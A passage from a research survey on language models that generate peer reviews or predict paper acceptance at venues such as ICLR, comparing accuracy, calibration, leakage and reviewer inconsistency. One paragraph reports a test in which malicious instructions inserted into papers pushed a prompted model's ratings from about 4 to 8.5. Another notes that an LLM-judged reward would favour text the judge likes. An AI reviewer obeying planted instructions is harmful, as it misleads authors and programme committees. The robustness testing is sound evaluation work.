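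OpenReviewer writes one review, but a conference decision is based on several. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, CycleReviewer, trained to write a set of reviews followed by a decision. It was built to give feedback to a second model that writes papers.

Their dataset, Review-5k, contains 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 with more than 16,000 reviews. They used 4,189 papers for training and 782 for testing. They trained Mistral-Large-2, which has 123 billion parameters, with LoRA-GA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

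In each training example they sorted the reviews from the lowest rating to the highest and put the final decision at the end. CycleReviewer therefore learns the probability

p(r₁, …, rₙ, d | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × p(d | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

where x is the paper, r₁ is the harshest review, rₙ is the most favourable one and d is the decision. Human reviewers do not write in this order, or with the other reviews in front of them. Weng and colleagues chose it to get a range of opinions, since a model that writes each review separately could easily produce several similar, middling ones. The overall score is the average of the simulated ratings. The model writes the decision itself, in the role of a senior reviewer, so the decision does not have to follow from a fixed cutoff on the average.

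Averaging simulated reviewers helps less than averaging real ones. Suppose a single rating has error variance σ² and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The average of n ratings then has error variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Simulated reviewers share the same weights, and the later ones take the earlier reviews as input, so their ratings are probably highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging four ratings reduces the variance by only 15%. If the model misjudges a whole research area, every simulated reviewer makes the same mistake.

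On the 782 test papers, CycleReviewer's decisions were 74.24% accurate, compared with 52.58% for GPT-4o and 48.05% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weng and colleagues report 75.40% for individual human experts. They also measured macro F1, which averages the results for accepted and rejected papers, so a model that ignores one class scores poorly. GPT-4o's macro F1 was 34.5, almost exactly the score of a model that gives every paper the same answer and is right 52.58% of the time. The prompted models were therefore barely distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones, and CycleReviewer was a large improvement on them.

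The near tie with human experts means less. Weng and colleagues define their score measures but do not explain how they turned one reviewer's rating into an accept or reject decision. A human reviewer's rating also influenced the decision it is supposed to predict, which gives the human figure an advantage unrelated to judgment.

The lowest rating per paper peaked at 3, 5 and 6 for both CycleReviewer and the human panels, so CycleReviewer was not simply giving every paper a safe middle score. But a model can match the distribution of human ratings and still assign them to the wrong papers.

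### Adding written reasoning

OpenReviewer and CycleReviewer go straight from the paper to the review. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to check novelty, weigh the reviewers' points and verify them against the paper before writing its review. OpenReview doesn't record how reviewers reached their opinions, so Zhu and colleagues used other language models to write these steps for 13,378 ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025.

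For the novelty check, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote three research questions about each paper. A smaller Qwen model turned them into search terms, which retrieved about 60 related papers. A ranking model picked the ten most relevant, and another model summarised how the submission compared with them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also analysed the paper's motivation, method and experiments.

Qwen then rewrote each human review, using details from the authors' reply to turn criticisms into specific suggestions. Gemini looked for evidence in the paper for each comment and assigned the comment a confidence level. Qwen used the original meta-review, the comments and Gemini's findings to write a new meta-review. Finally, Qwen removed examples that were incomplete or whose reasoning contradicted the verdict.

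The models that wrote this reasoning were given the real reviews, rebuttals and meta-review. Their steps lead to the known outcome, partly because the filter discarded those that did not. The trained model has to write similar steps at test time without this material, so its reasoning may explain a verdict without having produced it. Its writing style also comes as much from Qwen and Gemini as from ICLR's reviewers.

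Zhu and colleagues trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on the result and called it DeepReviewer-14B. They cut each training example to three lengths, so that an instruction can select one of three modes:

| Mode | What the model writes | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The final assessment only | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | Simulated reviews, verification, final assessment | 8,000 tokens |
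| Best | Novelty check with a live literature search, then everything in Standard | 14,500 tokens |

The extra writing helps a little, raising the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones from 0.326 in Fast mode to 0.355 in Best mode, where the output is nearly five times as long. The model therefore keeps most of its ability to rank papers without the written reasoning. In Standard mode, a user can also choose from one to six simulated reviewers. More reviewers generally improved ratings and decisions, but less consistently when the number was not four. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because most of the training papers had about four reviews.

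DeepReviewer-14B's decisions were 64.06% accurate on 652 test papers from ICLR 2024 and 68.78% accurate on 634 from ICLR 2025. The test papers came from a random tenth of the dataset, so the model had trained on other papers from the same years.

It was also harder to manipulate than prompted models. When Zhu and colleagues inserted malicious instructions into the papers, its average rating rose from 5.38 to 5.69, while that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 4.23 to 8.49. They attribute this resistance to its multi-stage reasoning. A simpler explanation is that training on thousands of examples with ratings mostly in the middle of the scale makes any model less responsive to an instruction to give a 10. Testing the Fast mode under the same attack would help show which explanation is right.

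*ReviewRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to review writing and combines it with a literature search. It prompts a model for three questions about the submission's background, and a retrieval system answers them from arXiv. The hard part of any such system is choosing the reward, because a program can easily compare a rating with the human average but can't easily check whether a criticism is correct. If the reward for the text comes from another language model, training will favour text which that model rates highly, even if its criticisms are wrong.

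### Why the reported accuracies cannot be ranked

CycleReviewer's 74% looks ten points better than DeepReviewer's 64%, although DeepReviewer is the newer system and Zhu and colleagues found it more accurate. The papers and the share of accepted ones differ between the tests:

| Model and tester | Test papers | Accuracy of always rejecting | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer-123B, Weng and colleagues | 782 from ICLR 2024 | Probably about 50% | 74.24% |
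| CycleReviewer-70B, Zhu and colleagues | 652 from ICLR 2024 | 56.3% | 63.04% |
| DeepReviewer-14B, Zhu and colleagues | 652 from ICLR 2024 | 56.3% | 64.06% |
| CycleReviewer-70B, Zhu and colleagues | 634 from ICLR 2025 | 68.9% | 67.82% |
| DeepReviewer-14B, Zhu and colleagues | 634 from ICLR 2025 | 68.9% | 68.78% |

DeepReviewer's accuracy is higher for 2025 than for 2024 because the 2025 papers include more rejections. Its 2025 accuracy is no higher than that of a program that rejects every paper. DeepReviewer did not reject every paper, since its F1 score was 0.62 and constant rejection would score about 0.41. But an author who wanted to know only the most likely decision would have done no worse by assuming rejection.

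A 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer scored 63% when Zhu and colleagues ran it on their own set of ICLR 2024 papers, eleven points below the result originally reported for a larger version. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because an 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher, at 63.5%. The retest may have included papers from CycleReviewer's training set, which would have raised its score.

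Label leakage could explain some of the gap. Weng and colleagues used LaTeX source from arXiv where they could get it and converted the PDFs of the rest. All the papers came from ICLR 2024, for which the public versions of accepted papers are camera-ready. Zhu and colleagues assembled DeepReview's dataset in much the same way, and Konan and colleagues found leftover source code far more often in its accepted papers than in its rejected ones. Nobody appears to have published the same count for Review-5k, so it remains unknown how much of the 74% comes from leakage.

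A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same clean papers. Konan and colleagues compared PaperScorer with other models this way, on a balanced set of roughly 1,670 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. They ran DeepReviewer in Standard mode with four simulated reviewers. For the models they had not trained, they adjusted the cutoff between accept and reject on a small separate sample wherever this improved accuracy.

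| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-7B | 59.7% | 0.618 | 0.22 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 64.9% | 0.667 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5, from text | 64.4% | 0.681 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5, from page images | 63.4% | 0.692 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from text | 62.8% | 0.673 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from page images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.38 |

With this many papers, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so DeepReviewer-14B and the large general-purpose models are effectively tied. DeepReviewer's accuracy may also be inflated, because its training data could include some of the test papers. Konan and colleagues describe it as trained on data up to ICLR 2024, but its training set lists 9,247 papers from ICLR 2025.

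This is still a good result for a 14-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. But training on thousands of real ICLR ratings did not make DeepReviewer better at predicting ICLR ratings than models that were only prompted.

### Trained and prompted reviewers

Zhu and colleagues' own results suggest what the training does. They compared DeepReviewer with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which they ran with the AI Scientist's reviewing prompt:

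| | DeepReviewer-14B | DeepSeek-R1, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of ratings, ICLR 2024 / 2025 | 1.31 / 1.34 | 4.16 / 4.77 |
| Decision accuracy | 64.1% / 68.8% | 52.5% / 42.6% |
| Picking the higher-rated of two papers | 62.4% / 64.0% | 62.1% / 62.9% |
| Rank correlation with human ratings | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.32 |

DeepReviewer was far better than R1 on measures that depend on how high or low its ratings are, but slightly better or about equal on measures that depend only on how the ratings rank the papers. R1's percentages are consistent with a sample of only about a hundred papers per year, so the small gaps may be due to chance. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have taught the model where ICLR's reviewers set the threshold for acceptance.

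Training could still be worthwhile if prompting cannot achieve the same result. Konan and colleagues tried prompts that asked for a more critical assessment. These prompts could bring the share of accepted papers closer to half, but they did not reliably make the decisions more accurate. A stricter prompt lowers all ratings, including those of papers that deserve to pass.

Newer general-purpose models start out less lenient. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without fine-tuning. The test used 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics, of which 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as oral presentations, the more selective category. Each model reviewed every paper once, with ICLR's reviewing steps in the prompt and web search turned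 off.

| Median rating (0 to 10) | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings did not differ significantly from human ratings on rejected papers or posters, so these two models largely no longer show the two-point overrating that OpenReviewer corrected in 2024. Gemini's ratings were still too high. None of the three models rated orals higher than posters, although human ratings were clearly higher for orals, and none ever gave a 0 or a 10.

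The reported test values fit about 50 papers per category, although the stated number is 100. If the sample was that small, the values correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude and 0.69 for Gemini, compared with 0.92 for the average human rating. The smaller sample would also make it easier to miss a modest difference between posters and orals. Half of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, which makes them easier to tell from rejects than ordinary accepted papers.

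Leakage is possible here too. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed the decisions printed in the PDFs, which suggests that the accepted papers were camera-ready versions, but they do not mention removing author names.

The study did not include a fine-tuned reviewer, but together with Konan and colleagues' test, it suggests that fine-tuning on reviews now offers little advantage over prompting a strong model to judge papers. Fine-tuning is still useful for making a small model competitive, which matters to a conference or author who does not want to send unpublished work to a commercial provider.

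### What imitation teaches

Training on review text rewards a model much more directly for knowing how severe a venue's reviewers are than for checking the paper to find the flaws that matter. A complaint about missing baselines or limited novelty fits many papers, so a model can assign it a high probability without reading closely. An error in a particular proof is specific to that paper, and often only one of the paper's four reviewers noticed it, so a model that writes the most probable review will tend to leave it out.

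If a model finds a real mistake that every human reviewer missed, its review becomes less similar to theirs, so a judge scoring similarity will mark it down.

Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to compare DeepReviewer's reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with those of other systems, and had it judge technical accuracy separately. Against OpenAI's o1 model, DeepReviewer won 88% of comparisons overall. On technical accuracy it won only 25%, lost 12% and drew the rest. Against Gemini's own reviews, it won 59% overall, but on technical accuracy it won 19% and lost 21%. Its clearest advantages were in constructive value and analytical depth, which are easier to judge from the text of a review alone. Gemini was also used to help write DeepReviewer's training data, so its judgments may have favoured that style.

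Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez grouped the weaknesses listed in the human reviews and in those generated by prompted models into 14 themes. The generated reviews mentioned missing comparisons with baselines more often than the human reviews did, and computing costs less often. Fine-tuning on human reviews would probably shift a model towards the human mix of complaints. That would make its reviews look more authentic, but a complaint about computing costs is only useful if the method is expensive.

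*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou and colleagues, 2025) found that even advanced models struggle to write criticisms that are sound and grounded in a paper's claims. *PeerCheck* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attempts to make generated reviews more like human ones did not consistently improve every model.

A better test would compare a model's reviews with known flaws rather than with human reviews. A researcher could alter a step in a proof or swap two columns of results, then check whether the review mentions the error and the rating falls. Rebuttals can also help identify flaws, because a criticism was probably right if the authors conceded it and changed the paper. Researchers could count how many of these conceded flaws a model finds from the initial submission, which neither the average rating nor the style of the review can show.

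## Training models that output only accept or reject

An acceptance predictor is trained to output one word per paper, accept or reject, without a review. Its training loss comes entirely from that verdict, whereas a review generator's loss is also spread across hundreds of words of prose. However, the training data don't include the reasons a paper was rejected. The accuracy such a model can reach depends heavily on its input.

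### How much each input reveals

Reviewers' ratings predict decisions best. Wen's rule of accepting papers with an average rating above 5.8 matched about 91% of ICLR 2025 decisions, while general-purpose language models given review text without ratings matched at most 81%. The 81% is much less certain than the 91%. Wen tested the rule on 10,512 papers but does not state how many the language models were given. All 28 accuracies listed for those models are whole percentages, which would be extremely unlikely with thousands of papers but is what a sample of 100 would produce. With 100 papers, an observed 81% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 88%. The 81% is also the highest of twelve text-only results, which average 75%.

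Wen's text models did worse, scoring 66% to 73%, when always predicting rejection would have scored 68%. They may have been poor models. Wen also trained a network on ratings and review text together, which reached 86.8%. That network could have matched the 5.8 rule by ignoring the text, so its lower score suggests a problem with the training. The text-only networks may have had the same problem.

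Review text seems to contain information that ratings lack. Jung and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the reviews of ICLR papers whose ratings averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted 35.4% of those with mostly positive comments and 18.8% of those with mostly negative ones. Dycke, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Assisting Decision Making in Scholarly Peer Review*, ranked submissions to ACL 2018 and found that review text and scores were both useful. Text may help most in separating papers with nearly tied ratings, which has little effect on overall accuracy.

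*Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation* reports how accurately BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted acceptance after training on parts of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, without any reviews. It was 58.8% accurate from the title, 59.3% from author information, 61.3% from a three-sentence summary of the research idea, and 68.5% from the title and abstract. The reported precision and recall imply an acceptance rate of about 42%, so always predicting rejection would be between 57% and 58% accurate. Using only the title or only author information was barely better than that.

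The abstract's advantage over the idea summary could come from the results, which the summaries leave out, or from label leakage. The abstracts came from OpenReview, where an accepted paper's abstract may be the final version, and final versions sometimes include a code link. If the link rates that Konan and colleagues found for ICLR 2024 held across the dataset, accepting only papers with a link would be about 66% accurate.

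| Input | Accuracy | Accuracy of always rejecting | Test papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 90.7% | 68% | 10,512 from ICLR 2025 |
| Review text, prompted models | 81% at most | Unknown | Probably 100 from ICLR 2025 |
| Review text, trained models | 73.1% at most | 68% | 10,512 from ICLR 2025 |
| Title and abstract | 68.5% | 57–58% | ICLR and NeurIPS, 2023–2025 |
| Research idea | 61.3% | 57–58% | ICLR and NeurIPS, 2023–2025 |
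| Whole paper, page images | 68.3% | 50% | About 1,670 from ICLR 2025–2026 |
| Whole paper, text | 66.0% | 50% | About 1,670 from ICLR 2025–2026 |

The rows come from different tests, so the difference between a model's accuracy and the constant answer's matters more than the accuracy itself. The last two rows are PaperScorer's.

### How PaperScorer learns from decisions

Konan and colleagues trained PaperScorer (October 2026) with a short prompt that describes the model as an expert reviewer, mentions ICLR's acceptance rate of about 30%, and requires Accept or Reject as the answer. The paper to be judged follows, as text or page images. Accept and Reject are each a single token in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, the underlying model, so a program can look up the probability of each at the answer position. The score p_accept is Accept's share of the two probabilities. It equals σ(ℓ), where ℓ =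 log P(Accept) − log P(Reject) and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). After training, the two words receive almost all of the probability at that position, so ignoring every other word loses little.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of the correct word. For the two decision words, this loss is approximately

−[z log p_accept + (1 − z) log(1 − p_accept)]

with z = 1 for an accepted paper and 0 for a rejected one. Its slope with respect to ℓ is p_accept − z. A rejected paper with a score of 0.9 therefore pushes the model nine times as hard as one with a score of 0.1. This is the same loss that logistic regression uses, with a language model in place of a weighted sum of features.

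The text version includes formulas and tables but no figures, and stops at 24,480 tokens. The image version shows whole pages at reduced resolution and uses roughly 1,240 tokens per page, so a typical ten-page paper takes half as many tokens. Konan and colleagues trained the main 7-billion-parameter models on four H200 GPUs, in two passes over the 21,141 ICLR papers in the training set.

Before training, the text model accepted virtually every paper. Konan and colleagues tried nineteen prompting methods, some with example papers and some with simulated panels of reviewers. Several made the model reject far more papers, but accuracy stayed between 48.6% and 53.3%. Fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%:

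| Model, on balanced ICLR papers | Accuracy | AUC | Accept / reject recall | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 69% / 67% | 0.48 |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 63% / 69% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 67% / 65% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a coding agent | 61.2% | 0.711 | 38% / 85% | 0.44 |

The image model is 2.3 points more accurate than the text model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.2) and 3.8 points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4 to 7.3). Konan and colleagues do not report a significance test against Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that was the most accurate of the untrained ones. The image model's advantage in accuracy is therefore modest. It has a firmer advantage in ranking, with an AUC 0.066 higher than GPT-5.5's (0.034 to 0.098).

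PaperScorer's scores also follow human ratings more closely than those of DeepReviewer-14B (0.48 against 0.38), although only DeepReviewer was trained on ratings. The comparison somewhat favours PaperScorer because it was trained on more papers, including some from ICLR 2026. Even so, training on decisions alone seems to be enough for a model to learn most of what it can infer about ratings from a paper.

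### Changes that did not improve accuracy

Reinforcement learning did much worse than supervised fine-tuning, although it let the model reason before answering. Accuracy was 55.0% from images and 56.1% from text, and both had an AUC of 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The text model still accepted 93% of papers. Konan and colleagues blame the reward, which is a single, noisy right-or-wrong signal.

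The starting point probably made this worse, because the untrained models accepted over 99% of papers with this prompt. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same paper. If all eight answer Accept, the decision part of the reward is the same for each and gives no direction for improvement. If each attempt has a 99% chance of ending in Accept, this happens 92% of the time. The answer's format also earns some reward and still varies, so the model mainly learns to format its answers correctly. Supervised fine-tuning works well in the same situation because its updates are largest when the model is confidently wrong. Starting reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, which gives mixed answers, would be a fairer test of whether reasoning helps.

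Larger models did not help much either. Compared with the 7-billion-parameter versions, a 3-billion-parameter model was 1.2 points less accurate from images and 1.1 points more accurate from text, and a 14-billion-parameter text model was 1.0 point more accurate. Almost none of these differences is statistically significant. More data helped more, as training on the full arXiv set instead of one about the size of the ICLR set raised accuracy on arXiv papers by 6.0 points for the image model and 2.5 for the text model.

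Konan and colleagues also attached machine-written reviews to each paper. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the image model's accuracy by 3.8 points on 2025 papers and 2.0 points on 2026 papers. They lowered the text model's accuracy by 1.1 points on 2025 papers and raised it by 0.7 points on 2026 papers. Reviews by a large Qwen model had similarly mixed effects. With several hundred papers per year, most of these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a reliable benefit. This is unsurprising, because a generated review adds little information to the paper beyond the reviewing model's background knowledge.

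None of the other additions helped consistently, whether a list of simple statistics about the paper, text and images together, or a thousand filler tokens before the answer to allow more computation. Models trained and tested with the paper's sections or pages in reverse order lost only 1.2 to 1.3 points. This is more consistent with a model relying on cues spread throughout the paper than with one following an argument from its premises to its conclusion.

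### Turning the score into a probability

The raw scores are slightly overconfident, and they assume that half of all papers are accepted. Konan and colleagues correct both problems by adding a temperature, τ, to the base-rate correction for models trained on balanced data:

p_cal = σ(ℓ / τ + log(π / (1 − π)))

where π is again the conference's acceptance rate. A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards the base rate, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. They chose the τ that gave the real decisions in a separate validation set the highest probability. That set had the natural mix of decisions, 31% accepted for ICLR, so the second term accounts for the base rate and τ only has to correct overconfidence. The result was 1.25 for the ICLR image model and 1.14 for the text model.

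Suppose the image model gives a paper a raw score of 0.80. Dividing its log-odds by 1.25 lowers this to 0.75, which is the estimate for a balanced set of papers. Adjusting for ICLR's acceptance rate of 31% lowers it further, to 0.58.

The correction does not change the decisions. The model still outputs Accept when ℓ is at least zero, or equivalently when p_cal is at least π. So at ICLR, Accept means only that the paper's estimated chance of acceptance is at least 31%, and fewer than half of the Accept outputs are correct.

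To measure calibration, Konan and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On balanced ICLR papers, temperature scaling reduced the gap from 0.049 to 0.031 for the image model and from 0.027 to 0.023 for the text model. On a natural mix of papers, the base-rate term had a much larger effect, reducing the average error in the probabilities from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.04.

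A well-calibrated model may still rarely be confident. PaperScorer was at least 70% confident for about a third of the balanced set of ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were correct. Its accuracy on the rest must therefore have been about 63%. Jev, a cheap commercial model from TypeSafe AI, was also roughly calibrated after correction, but it was at least 70% confident for only 6% of papers, so it would rarely give an author a definite answer.

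### What word counts and paper length can predict

Konan and colleagues also fitted a much simpler model, a logistic regression on about sixty features that a short program can count. It reached 61.1% on ICLR and 62.5% on arXiv. The table gives some of its weights, standardised so their sizes are comparable. A positive weight means the feature is associated with acceptance.

| Feature | ICLR | arXiv |
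|---|---|---|
| Paper length | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Sentences in the abstract | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Vocabulary richness | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| References to figures, per page | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| References to appendices, per page | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Mentions an ablation (a test with one component removed) | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Uses of the word "novel" | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Mentions statistical significance or error bars | −0.01 | −0.03 |
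| Average sentence length | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Paper length has by far the largest weight, at 0.47. This means that, all else equal, a paper one standard deviation longer than average has 1.6 times the odds of acceptance. In a balanced set, that raises a 50% chance to about 62%.

Longer papers may report more work, which reviewers reward. But length may also result from review, because authors with persuadable reviewers may have added more to their ICLR papers, and most accepted arXiv papers were uploaded after review. PaperScorer trained on the same files, so some of its accuracy may also come from these additions. Repeating the analysis on ICLR's initial submissions from 2020 to 2023 would show how much of the length effect existed before review.

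The gap between 61% and 68% may overstate how much a language model extracts that counting cannot. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, found a smaller gap after adding individual words. Their logistic regression combined document counts with word frequencies from the first 30,000 characters of each paper, giving more weight to words that are common in one paper but rare in others. They trained it on PaperScorer's ICLR training set and compared it with the released 3-billion-parameter text model on the same 1,667 test papers. The regression had an AUC of 0.700 and PaperScorer had 0.720, and their rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.731.

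A model that ignores word order and scores a paper in seven milliseconds on an ordinary processor achieves about nine tenths of the language model's improvement over guessing. PaperScorer's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of understanding. PaperScorer may still use the meaning of the text, because strong papers may use different words from weak ones, and both models could be detecting the same difference from different evidence. Yang and Wang did not test the image model, which has a somewhat higher AUC.

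Yang and Wang tested whether the regression and PaperScorer respond to the same changes in a paper. They instructed a language model to rewrite single paragraphs to sound more convincing without changing the facts or the strength of the claims. Automated checks removed rewrites that broke these rules, leaving about 17 per paper for 198 papers. The two models showed no detectable agreement on which rewrites were improvements, with an average correlation of −0.008. The planned analysis used reduced numerical precision, and rounding errors obscured the small changes in score, but the correlation was still near zero when Yang and Wang repeated the scoring at full precision.

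The rewrites barely changed PaperScorer's scores. The highest-scoring of five rewrites beat a randomly chosen one by less than 2 points out of 100, while scores typically differ between papers by about 23 points. Konan and colleagues found larger effects when a coding agent edited whole sections of 30 borderline papers and could add technical detail. The largest change over four rounds of editing averaged 5 to 6 points for the experiments and discussion sections, and about 4 for the introduction and background. Part of this effect comes from picking the largest of several changes, which tends to be positive even when the changes are random. Both experiments suggest that polishing the prose of a finished paper has little effect on its score.

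### How much the appearance of a paper contributes

*Deep Paper Gestalt* (Huang, 2018) proposed that a paper's visual appearance alone could predict acceptance. Huang's image classifier was 92% accurate on papers from CVPR 2018, but he used workshop papers as the rejects, and their format could explain much of that accuracy. The survey *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) describes a 2019 model by Shen and colleagues that combined an image of the manuscript with its text.

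Konan and colleagues tested the idea on anonymous papers in matching formats. They shrank ten pages of each paper, tiled them into one image of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels, and trained a new model on these images. It was 66.1% accurate, level with the text model and 2.2 points below the model given full pages. To check how much text remained legible, they had the untrained image model transcribe the pages. It recovered about 80% of the text from full pages and about 30% from the tiled image.

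Accuracy therefore fell only slightly when most of the text became illegible, which supports Huang's conjecture but doesn't prove it. The remaining 30% could contain many of the words that Yang and Wang's regression used, and the fine-tuned model may read more than the untrained one. Konan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of appearance from that of the text that is still readable.

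It is also unclear what "appearance" means. A tiled image shows a paper's length and number of figures, both of which are associated with acceptance in the simple regression. It also shows any coloured revisions. Training on the arXiv papers would avoid that clue, but Konan and colleagues did not train a tiled-image model on them. Replacing every letter with a random one, while keeping the layout and figures, would test appearance without readable text. Printing all revisions in black would remove the colour clue. Even if the conjecture passed both tests, it would remain unclear whether good figures and a careful layout influence reviewers directly or are more common in the work of careful researchers.

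### Learning from comparisons between papers

Accept/reject labels are coarse because a paper that barely missed acceptance gets the same label as a hopeless one. Ratings are finer, but their average changes from year to year. Konan and colleagues found that accepted ICLR papers averaged 6.47 in 2025 and 5.40 in 2026, though the 2026 records contain only scores from before the discussion. A model trained to predict raw ratings has to learn these shifts as well as the differences between papers.

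Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *NAIPv2*, avoid this by training on pairs of papers from the same research field and year. In the usual form of this method, the model assigns each paper a score s, and the probability that paper i is the better of the two is

P(i better than j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Training minimises −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) for each pair in which paper i had the better reviews, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores for the two papers. If reviewers in one field and year gave every paper an extra half point, the difference between the review scores of any two papers in that group would stay the same, so training does not push the model to learn that shift. Zhao and colleagues use a Review Tendency Signal, which combines the reviewers' scores with their stated confidence, to decide which paper had the better reviews. After training, the model can score a single paper.

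Zhao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.782 on ICLR papers and a rank correlation of 0.432 with the review outcome. PaperScorer's image model has a lower AUC (0.736) but a higher correlation with ratings (0.48). The test papers differ, so neither comparison shows which training method is better. A fair test would require training the same model on the same papers with each target.

Pairwise training discards information that would help predict decisions. If ICLR accepts a larger share of papers in one field than in another, a model trained only on pairs within fields can't learn this. That is an advantage if the goal is to measure quality rather than predict decisions. Comparing papers within a field also doesn't remove preferences that apply there. If reviewers in that field favour longer papers, the longer paper in each pair will tend to have the better reviews, and the model will learn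 to prefer it. The model's scores also need a separate cutoff before they can predict acceptance.

*From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes a model that compares papers both in training and in use. It argues that training on absolute scores teaches rules specific to one conference and period. Its training also uses reinforcement learning, but rewards correct comparisons. This avoids one problem with PaperScorer's version, because a model choosing between two papers cannot answer Accept to everything, though it might still favour whichever comes first.

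Comparing papers in pairs at inference takes a lot of compute. The 13,763 papers that received a decision at ICLR 2026 form almost 95 million pairs, so the model compares only a sample and combines the results into a ranking. NAIPv2 would need one pass per paper.

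## How randomness in decisions limits accuracy and complicates comparison

PaperScorer labels 68% of ICLR papers correctly on a balanced test set. How good that is depends on how predictable the decisions are. If different reviewers would have reversed many of them, even a perfect judge of papers would score well below 100%. The best evidence of how often decisions would change comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

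### Two committees for the same papers

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They randomly chose about 170 of 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two groups, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups covered the same expertise. The groups reviewed the chosen papers independently, and each paper's authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each group. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either group decided to accept it.

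*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. NeurIPS had grown to 9,122 submissions by then. The chairs split the reviewers at random for each paper, rather than once for all papers, and assigned two area chairs who answered to different senior area chairs. The committees did not know about the duplicates, and the submitting authors found out just before their reviews arrived.

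| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepts that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of one committee's rejects that the other accepted | 18% | 15% |

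A new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers and would again have rejected most of the others. The margin of error is about 7 points for the 2014 disagreement rate and about 3 points for the 2021 rate, so the experiments provide no evidence that the conference's growth made decisions more or less consistent.

Area chairs did not always see the disputed papers as close calls, though many presumably were. In 2021 they could mark a decision that might go the other way. Counting disagreements that involve such a mark as agreements lowers the disagreement rate only from 23.0% to 16.0%. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

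The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. They picked 29 and 25 papers for oral or spotlight presentations, with only 3 in common. When one committee highlighted a paper, the other rejected it 48% of the time, almost as often as for a poster (51%). This may partly explain why the prompted models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested did not rate orals above posters.

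Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled each rating as a sum of three parts,

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where fᵢ is the part of paper i's rating that its reviewers share, bⱼ is reviewer j's general leniency, and εᵢⱼ is reviewer j's particular opinion of paper i. From about 6,000 ratings, they estimated the variances of these parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, half of the variation therefore comes from opinions that a paper's other reviewers do not share. In their simulation with three reviewers per paper, this alone meant that one committee would accept only about 63% of the other's accepts. The observed figure was about 50%, which is within the margin of error for so few accepted papers.

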